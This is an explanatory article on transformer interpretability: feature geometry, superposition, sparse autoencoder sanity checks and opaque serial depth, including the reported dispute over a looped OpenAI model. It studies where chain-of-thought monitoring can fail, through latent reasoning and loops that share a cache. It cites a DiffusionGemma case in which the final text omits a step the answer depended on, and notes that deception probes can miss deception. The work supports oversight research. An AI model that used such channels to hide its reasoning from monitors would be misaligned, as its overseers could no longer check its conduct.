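Steering halfway toward the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. An equally large push in a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours. In about 50,000 excerpts of web text, the activations also clustered around the seven days, with none in between. For this model, the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

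### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only token numbers, so it has to learn the length of each token.

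The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count after the first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Replacing the activation's component in the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

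A dictionary-learning method related to SAEs divided the curve into ten features, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues describe the ten features and the curve as two views of the same representation. Someone who saw only the features could easily miss that they belong together.

The paper gives two reasons why one direction would not be enough. The first is resolution, since the model would need either very long vectors or very small gaps to keep 150 counts distinguishable along a single ray. Normalization makes this worse because it compresses a ray into an arc of at most 180 degrees.

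The second reason is that attention compares vectors with dot products. If the character count and the line width were single numbers, their dot product would be 2,000 for a line with 40 of 50 characters filled and 4,000 for a line with 50 of 80 filled, even though the first line is closer to its end. If they are represented as curves, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the score peaks when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but inside one such head the best-aligned pairs reached nearly 1.

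The architecture therefore helps explain why this feature is curved. But the explanation is about efficiency, so it doesn't prove that every model that breaks lines correctly must use a curve.

### Room for more features than dimensions

A stream with 4,096 coordinates can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means storing more features than that, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces contain a very large number of such directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and there is only about a 1% chance that even one pair has a cosine above 0.12.

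The cost is interference. Suppose each $v_i$ has length 1 and a neuron reads feature $i$ with a dot product:

$$x\cdot v_i=a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

If 20 other features are active with strength 1, the sum on the right is typically about $\sqrt{20}\times0.016\approx0.07$, small enough to ignore. If 10,000 are active, it is about 1.6, more than the feature itself contributes. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

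This geometry holds for any vectors, not just those in transformers. It also makes superposition unavoidable for a model that stores more than $d$ features as directions, because at most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to each other. But the architecture doesn't determine how many features a model stores.

### When superposition pays

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to study when networks use superposition. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses them into $m<n$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list (vectors are columns here):

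$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Training minimizes $\sum_iI_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, where the importance $I_i$ determines how much an error in feature $i$ costs.

The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. With $W=(1,0)$, the model stores the first feature and always outputs the average for the second. With $W=(1,-1)$, it stores both with opposite signs, so $h=x_1-x_2$. If only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive, and ReLU returns $x_1$ for the first feature and 0 for the second. If only the second is active, $h$ is negative, and the outputs are 0 and $x_2$. The model makes errors only when both features are active. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3.

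If the two features are equally important and independent, and we set $b$ to zero for every feature that the model stores, the expected losses are as follows:

| How often each feature is active | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when storing both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is better when each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. ReLU is essential, because without it the output for the first feature would be $-x_2$ whenever only the second was active. A purely linear model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

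The trained toy models also switched abruptly between these strategies. With five features and two dimensions, a model whose features were always active stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

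The sparsity of features comes from the data and their importance from the training objective, so networks with the same architecture can differ in whether they have superposition. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

Designers can also change the architecture to make neurons easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only the most active neurons pass on their values. To score each neuron, a second language model described the texts that activate it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than from having more neurons.

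### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers use SAEs to recover features from superposition, and they often score each *latent* (one entry of the SAE's hidden layer) in a similar way. Heap and colleagues asked whether such scores show that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

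| Version | Weights | Input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | As they were before training | One fixed vector per token |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | One fixed random vector per token |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, apart from the embedding and unembedding matrices | The trained embeddings |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

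Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether markers in a text highlighted the tokens that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and all three versions with random weights overlapped. The noise control scored near chance. Training affected the scores more in the smallest models.

The noise control scored badly despite having all the learned weights, while the other altered versions, which had learned little or nothing, scored well. In all the high-scoring versions, a given token always entered the network as the same vector. The score can therefore reflect the text and the architecture without any learned computation.

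Heap and colleagues suggest why random layers might preserve so much structure. If the input vectors are already sums of a few features, $x=Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then a random matrix $W$ turns $x$ into $(WD)z$, a sum of the same features in new directions. In toy experiments, random MLPs even made some inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues don't establish which of these effects matters more in the Pythia models.

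The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. In networks with random weights, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "tasks", even in deep layers. In trained networks, the variety grew with depth, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had accurate explanations. These latents are much better evidence of learned computation than a high average score.

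SAEs can also reveal the effects of training in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess transformers in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly during training. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

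This doesn't mean that random directions work as well as learned ones, because the least restricted version let each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, far above the cosines near 0.02 between random directions in that space.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions, placed at random in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents per activation, recovered 43%. This is a severe test because, by the earlier formula, 20 active features cause interference of about 0.45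 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.07 in 4,096. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found a model's true features, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

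Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs and grew with longer training. Many of the unshared latents had good explanations, so each SAE lacks some interpretable latents that another has.

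The language model was identical in every run, so the disagreement comes from the SAEs. The model may still have a definite set of features, but one SAE's dictionary isn't a complete list of them. Failing to find a feature related to deception in that dictionary therefore doesn't rule out that the model has one.

Curved features might explain part of the disagreement. An SAE has to approximate a curve with separate directions, as in the character-counting example, and different runs could divide the curve at different points.

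Agreement between seeds doesn't prove accuracy either. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs trained with the $\|h\|_1$ penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, but TopK SAEs recovered the most features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

### When attention and data together predict the shape

Researchers can sometimes predict the shape of a representation in detail from the architecture and the data. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step the process may change state, and it emits one of three tokens. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities are the observer's *belief*, which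 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found such patterns represented linearly in trained transformers.

Exact updating works one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues proposed that attention computes an additive approximation, which treats each token as separate evidence:

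$$\text{belief}_i\approx P(S_i)+\sum_{j\le i}\big[P(S_i\mid z_j)-P(S_i)\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, $z_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. A token's influence is multiplied by $\zeta=1-3p$ with each further step back. With $p=0.15$, $\zeta$ is 0.55, so a token three steps back has about 17% of the influence of the current one.

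In trained one-layer models, the attention weights and value vectors closely followed these predictions. The activations after attention formed the fractal given by the additive formula, which differs from the exact fractal. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the exact one. The predictions were less accurate when the tokens revealed the hidden state more clearly.

If $p$ is greater than 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative. A token must then push the belief one way at odd distances and the opposite way at even distances. Softmax makes all of a head's attention weights positive, so a single head can't do this, and models with one head performed worse. In models with two heads, the heads had opposite value vectors, and one handled odd distances and the other even.

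Softmax and the data together create the need for a second head, since the same architecture needs only one when $\zeta$ is positive. A second head therefore seems necessary under those conditions, but Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that attention performs the additive update and then confirmed the consequences in small models, without proving that every accurate model must work this way.

### Similar features in different models

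If different architectures learn the same features, the shared cause may be the data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. These models differ considerably in design (T5 has a separate encoder, for example), but they all learned very similar features of the board. A method that needed no labeled boards recovered the layout with up to 99% accuracy. However, Othello has only one set of rules, so models have less room to differ than they do with ordinary language.

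The weekday circle appears in several families of language models. Gupta and colleagues found its seven separate states in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL, the states were clear mainly for movements along the circle. But these models all learned from similar text, and Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which statistical patterns in the data were enough to produce such shapes. They also cite work that found a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation. The same shape in two models is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

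Findings from one model size may not hold at another. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking experiments on open models and found that size alone didn't determine how well a model predicted line breaks. The tests with random networks and with different seeds suggest that some of the tools also become less reliable with scale.

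## Serial depth: how much reasoning fits between written tokens

Reading a model's chain of thought to explain its answer assumes that whatever drives the answer appears in the text. The transformer architecture partly supports this assumption. A standard transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps between one written token and the next, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. Deeper networks can do longer calculations between tokens, and some newer designs are much deeper than ordinary transformers.

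### Why late layers reach early ones only through tokens

Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after $l$ layers. In the next layer, the MLP reads only position $i$ and the attention heads read positions up to $i$, so $x_i^{(l+1)}$ depends only on $x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}$. Information can move up to the next layer or right to a later position, but never down. If a 60-layer model computes a result in layer 50, only layers 51 to 60 can use it, at that position and at later ones, however much text follows.

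Information from later layers can reach earlier layers only through the output. The last layer produces probabilities, the sampler picks a token, and that token's embedding enters the first layer at the next position. Models also store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them (the *KV cache*). But each layer reads only the entries that the same layer wrote, so the cache doesn't carry information from later layers to earlier ones.

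A token can carry far less information than the residual stream. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits. Its residual stream has 1,152 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

The transformer architecture limits sequential steps by construction, but it doesn't limit parallel work in the same way. Over 1,000 tokens, a model does 1,000 forward passes' worth of computation, but no chain of dependent steps can be longer than one pass unless it goes through a written token.

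### Why some problems need many steps in sequence

Complexity theorists measure sequential work with circuits. A circuit breaks a computation into simple gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest chain in which each gate uses the result of the one before. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth is the time the computation would take with unlimited processors. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three levels, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

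Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in 2022 that constant-depth circuits can compute a simplified transformer, in which each head spreads its attention evenly over its highest-scoring positions. These circuits use threshold gates, which can have any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. Merrill and Sabharwal extended the result in 2023 to softmax attention with limited numerical precision. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that one pass of a transformer over $n$ tokens needs a depth that is either constant or proportional to $\log n$, depending on the assumptions.

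Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of reasonable size and logarithmic depth can't solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves quickly. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. If the conjectures hold, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve large enough cases in a single pass, whatever its weights. Each intermediate token it writes adds another pass, so the total depth grows with the length of the text.

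For large enough cases of such problems, writing out intermediate steps is conditionally necessary. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give a size at which a 60-layer model has to start writing.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind assign a numerical depth to a specific model. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, provided the number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this size limit, a giant lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, or applies a function such as ReLU or the exponential to a single number.

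A researcher then marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the input tokens and every token the model writes. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth needed to compute any readable point from the readable points before it. The count restarts at every token, so a 10,000-token chain of thought has no more opaque serial depth than its deepest single pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any working circuit gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an MLP that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons, and one output:

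| Layer | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The same method works for a language model. In Gemma 3 1B, multiplying the stream by a matrix takes 12 levels, one for the products and 11 for adding up 1,152 of them. The model has 22 layers whose heads attend only to the last 512 tokens, each with a depth of 169, and four layers whose heads attend to all $T$ tokens, each with a depth of $151+2\log_2T$. The embedding, final normalization and unembedding add 48 levels.

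| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370+8\log_2T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036+10\log_2T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482+16\log_2T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322+20\log_2T$ | 11,662 |

Text length has little effect on serial depth: doubling the text adds only eight levels to the smallest model. Most of the 4,490 levels are additions inside matrix products, so they don't each correspond to a step of reasoning. The model has only 26 rounds of attention and 26 MLPs in which to use the results of those additions.

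Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes bounds from a model's code. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than those found by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower, but their example also had only 28 layers. For Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model had the higher bound. Using the same program, Engels, McDougall and colleagues got 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter one (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026).

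The differences between whole families of designs are much larger. With $L$ layers, width $D$ and $T$ tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the bound grows as follows:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning for $T_{cot}$ steps | $L\,T_{cot}(\log T+\log D)$ |
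| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A recurrent layer passes a running state from each token to the next, so a chain of steps can run the length of the text. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so information passed between steps doesn't have to fit into a single token. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give a serial depth of 1,800 for the ordinary transformer, about 1.7 million for the recurrent one, and 1.8 million for 1,000 steps of latent reasoning.

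### Which points count as readable

All these figures depend on which points the researcher marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two guides for choosing them, though both leave room for judgment. The first is to test whether people, or a monitoring model, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone. The second is to look at how the model was trained. If it learned to imitate human writing, its words probably mean much what they mean to people, while a vector that training shaped only to be useful probably has no such meaning.

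*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a fixed test for whether a point in a model counts as readable, which researchers can apply before training begins. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human media at that point, such as text, code or images. The model must output only tokens whose meaning comes from that pretraining, apart from a few markers such as "end of text", and must not have been altered to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, because that would adjust them like any other hidden layer. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that produced the work, also wants developers to disclose the result.

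COCONUT, a latent-reasoning method from Meta, fails this test because its states aren't tokens. A model that learns to reason in newly invented tokens also fails. The two papers disagree about designs that feed back a blend of several token embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining.

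Because the test is decided in advance, it doesn't account for what later training does to the text. Reinforcement learning could turn a model's chain of thought into gibberish without changing the model's serial depth.

Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with width $d$ and $S$ tokens, they estimate

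$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2d\rceil+\lceil\log_2S\rceil+17\big)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Each layer has four large matrix products in a row: into the heads, out of the heads, into the MLP and out of the MLP. Each costs about $\log_2d$ levels. Adding up the values from $S$ positions costs $\log_2S$. The 17 consists of seven levels for the query-key products in a head of width 128, two because the MLP is four times as wide as the stream, and eight for smaller operations.

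In a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing 131,072 tokens, each layer adds $4\times13+17+17=86$ levels, for a total depth of 5,160. Running the whole stack four times before each token raises the depth to 20,640. Making the text eight times longer instead adds only 180 levels.

Ordinary scaling also increases depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They also find that no open model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

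### Why the two papers' numbers aren't comparable

For Gemma 3 1B at its longest context, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a serial depth of 4,490 and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. The figures differ because the two groups define gates differently. With fixed weights, computing $\text{ReLU}(a_1w_1+a_2w_2)$ takes three levels of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates, one each for the products, the sum and ReLU. It takes only one of Sheffield and colleagues' gates, because the result is a function of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$.

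They also pack two 16-bit activations into each 32-bit number, so one gate can combine four activations. They compute normalization divisors alongside the matrix products instead of before them. These changes cut the depth of a short-range layer from 169 to 73.

The Redwood formula gives a depth of 5,160 for the 60-layer example and about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Mixing the two scales can be badly misleading, because Gemma's depth of 11,662 on the other scale makes it look more than twice as deep as the example. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both counted the same way.

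### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer* runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that looping only means reusing layers. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs a stack of 22 layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 22.

At equal depth, a looped model seems no harder to monitor than an ordinary one. The concern is that looping makes depth easy to increase. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, and more layers make training slower and more expensive. A looped model can sometimes run more loops after training, with little or no extra work. According to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the deepest looped transformer in the academic literature ran up to 64 loops at test time.

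More loops don't always help. A literature survey in the post found that larger models use fewer loops, and that the largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. However, an AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers.

The number of loops also limits depth only if the model keeps a separate KV cache for each loop. Some designs save memory by sharing cache slots between loops. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first loop reads what the previous token's sixth loop stored. Information has passed from a later loop to an earlier one without going through a written token, and this can happen again at every position. Each token adds five loops to the chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 loops long, even though no token received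 more than ten. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that such sharing makes depth grow in proportion to the length of the text.

Probes on a model's hidden loops may only detect information that was already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Linear probes detected the leak perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embeddings alone. The probes were reading the input, so their success revealed nothing about what happened in the loops. The model was tiny, but probe studies of larger models need the same controls.

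### Recurrent layers and the case of Kimi-K3

Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces much of its attention with recurrent layers. By the formula for recurrent layers, its depth should grow with every token. Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase, because the update in these layers is linear. Let $M$ be the running state, and let each token $t$ change it to $A_tM+B_t$. Two updates in a row give

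$$A_2(A_1M+B_1)+B_2=(A_2A_1)M+(A_2B_1+B_2)$$

which is again a single update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and cover 1,024 tokens in ten rounds instead of 1,024. It doesn't matter that the model actually runs one token at a time, since depth refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at each step, which blocks this shortcut.

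Each round still contains a matrix product, so Kimi-K3 clearly has more depth per layer than a standard transformer. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking layers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is another outlier because it rescales small matrices with an iterative procedure, the kind that DeepSeek uses to keep the mixing matrices in hyper-connections doubly stochastic. The procedure runs twice in each of 61 layers and takes about 100 levels each time, for a total of about 12,200. It acts on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting it a flaw in their definition. Without it, the deepest path is 25% shorter.

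### DiffusionGemma and its intermediate text

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, doesn't write from left to right. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all candidate tokens according to their probabilities. Whether these intermediate states count as readable changes its depth enormously:

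| Model | Upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, its left-to-right counterpart | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

Engels and colleagues argue that the states are mostly readable. When they reduced each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. In conversations with users, even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so the model was mainly passing along guesses about that text.

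Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because the vectors aren't tokens and pretraining gave them no clear human meaning. Both positions are reasonable. The benchmark result shows that the model can work through a channel of readable tokens with no loss in performance on average, but the unmodified model may still put other information in the vectors. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavier reinforcement learning could make the vectors more opaque.

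The final text can omit reasoning steps even when the intermediate states are readable. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to compute the following numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who saw only the finished text would miss a step that the answer depended on. In broader tests, monitors learned about as much from DiffusionGemma's final text as from Gemma 4's. But those responses spanned several blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes blocks one after another, as an ordinary transformer writes tokens. The tests therefore provide little evidence about reasoning within one block.

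### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its coming model, Astra, as a looped transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, responded that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations instead of words.)

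OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues cite his statement about depth but refer only to reporting that Astra *may* be looped.

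A looped model does more computation between tokens, but it can still write a chain of thought. Some of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding of this. Kahn, for example, describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

Greenblatt welcomed the openness about depth but pointed out that Astra's depth could be adjustable, set low for now and easy to increase. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at much greater depth, whether it was unusually good at reasoning without a chain of thought, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in later models. Pachocki's statement answers none of these questions. It also doesn't specify whether "depth" covers one token or a whole response, which matters if loops share a cache.

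Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected to the form of the argument. He asked experts on circuit complexity and reported their view that a depth limit is really useful only if it is very low. A limit in the hundreds would be a "fake bound". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

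OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so it is hard to judge how large a change "within a factor of two" allows. Sheffield and colleagues think that the company's best models before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. At the historical pace, a doubling alone would take three to four years. An increase of this size would still be tiny compared with the increase from latent reasoning, where 1,000 steps multiply the depth by 1,000.

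OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth plausibly contributed, while Pachocki attributes the downward trend in monitorability to non-architectural causes.

### What a limit on depth can't rule out

All the published figures are upper bounds. Gemma 3 1B needs at most 4,490 levels between tokens, but a more efficient circuit might need far fewer. Comparing two models' bounds is therefore reliable only if researchers have searched equally thoroughly for a shallow circuit for each model.

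A low bound on serial depth can still leave room for a lot of reasoning, because many tasks that look sequential can be done in parallel. For example, a circuit can compute a running balance over 1,000 payments in ten levels by adding them in pairs, instead of taking 1,000 steps in sequence. Trained models may learn such shortcuts, and a wide network can also evaluate many possibilities at once.

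Small increases in depth may matter too. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments measuring the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without a chain of thought. Having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of task length. If that held more widely, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on the experiments, cautions that they had several confounders and that extra loops probably add less than extra layers.

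Nobody has established how much serial depth is safe. The post quotes one proposal, by Fabien Roger, under which a model no longer relies mainly on text if it can perform more than 100,000 operations in sequence between readable tokens. Roger counts about 400 sequential operations in one pass of GPT-3. The Redwood formula gives about 8,000, using GPT-3's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 could therefore loop about 250 times within the threshold by Roger's count, but only about 12 times by the Redwood formula.

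When a task needs more depth than one pass can provide, some of the work has to go through the tokens, but not necessarily all of it. A model that solves a long arithmetic problem has to write down intermediate results. It doesn't have to write why it flattered the user in the last sentence, since that decision may take few enough steps to fit within one pass. The model may also use the tokens differently from how a reader would interpret them. The architecture sets the limit on depth and makes writing necessary for tasks that exceed it, but a chain of thought that people can read correctly is a regularity learned in training.

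Researchers therefore have to test it separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. If performance drops, the model may have been using something in the text that a human reader wouldn't see. Unfamiliar wording can also hurt performance, so the test works better after light training on both versions. Sheffield and colleagues cite a related experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. This suggests most of the useful information in that model's reasoning was in its ordinary meaning.

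## What safety claims about future models can rest on

A developer can support a safety claim about a future model only with properties that the model will share with models people have already studied. What the developer has to check depends on how strongly the architecture supports each assumption behind the claim:

| Grade | What to check on the new model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the design still contains the component | Logits lie on an ellipsoid only if the model ends in LayerNorm or RMSNorm |
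| Generic property | Numerical precision and training conditions | Different prompts give different vectors, but rounding activations to 4 bits caused some collisions |
| Conditional necessity | Whether the model does the task as accurately as the proof requires, with the same components | The trigger task forces a softmax head to use a sink, but a gated head can switch itself off instead |
| Learned regularity | The property itself, measured again | The direction that represents sentiment |

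Most safety claims rest on several grades of assumption, and a claim is only as reliable as the weakest of them. For example, splitting a logit into contributions is a mathematical identity, but predicting the effect of removing a particular head also depends on self-repair, which is learned.

### "The probe found no deception, so there is none"

A deception probe can miss information that is present in a form it can't read, so a negative result shows at most that the probe detected no deception in the activations tested. How reassuring that is depends on how often the probe catches deception when it occurs.

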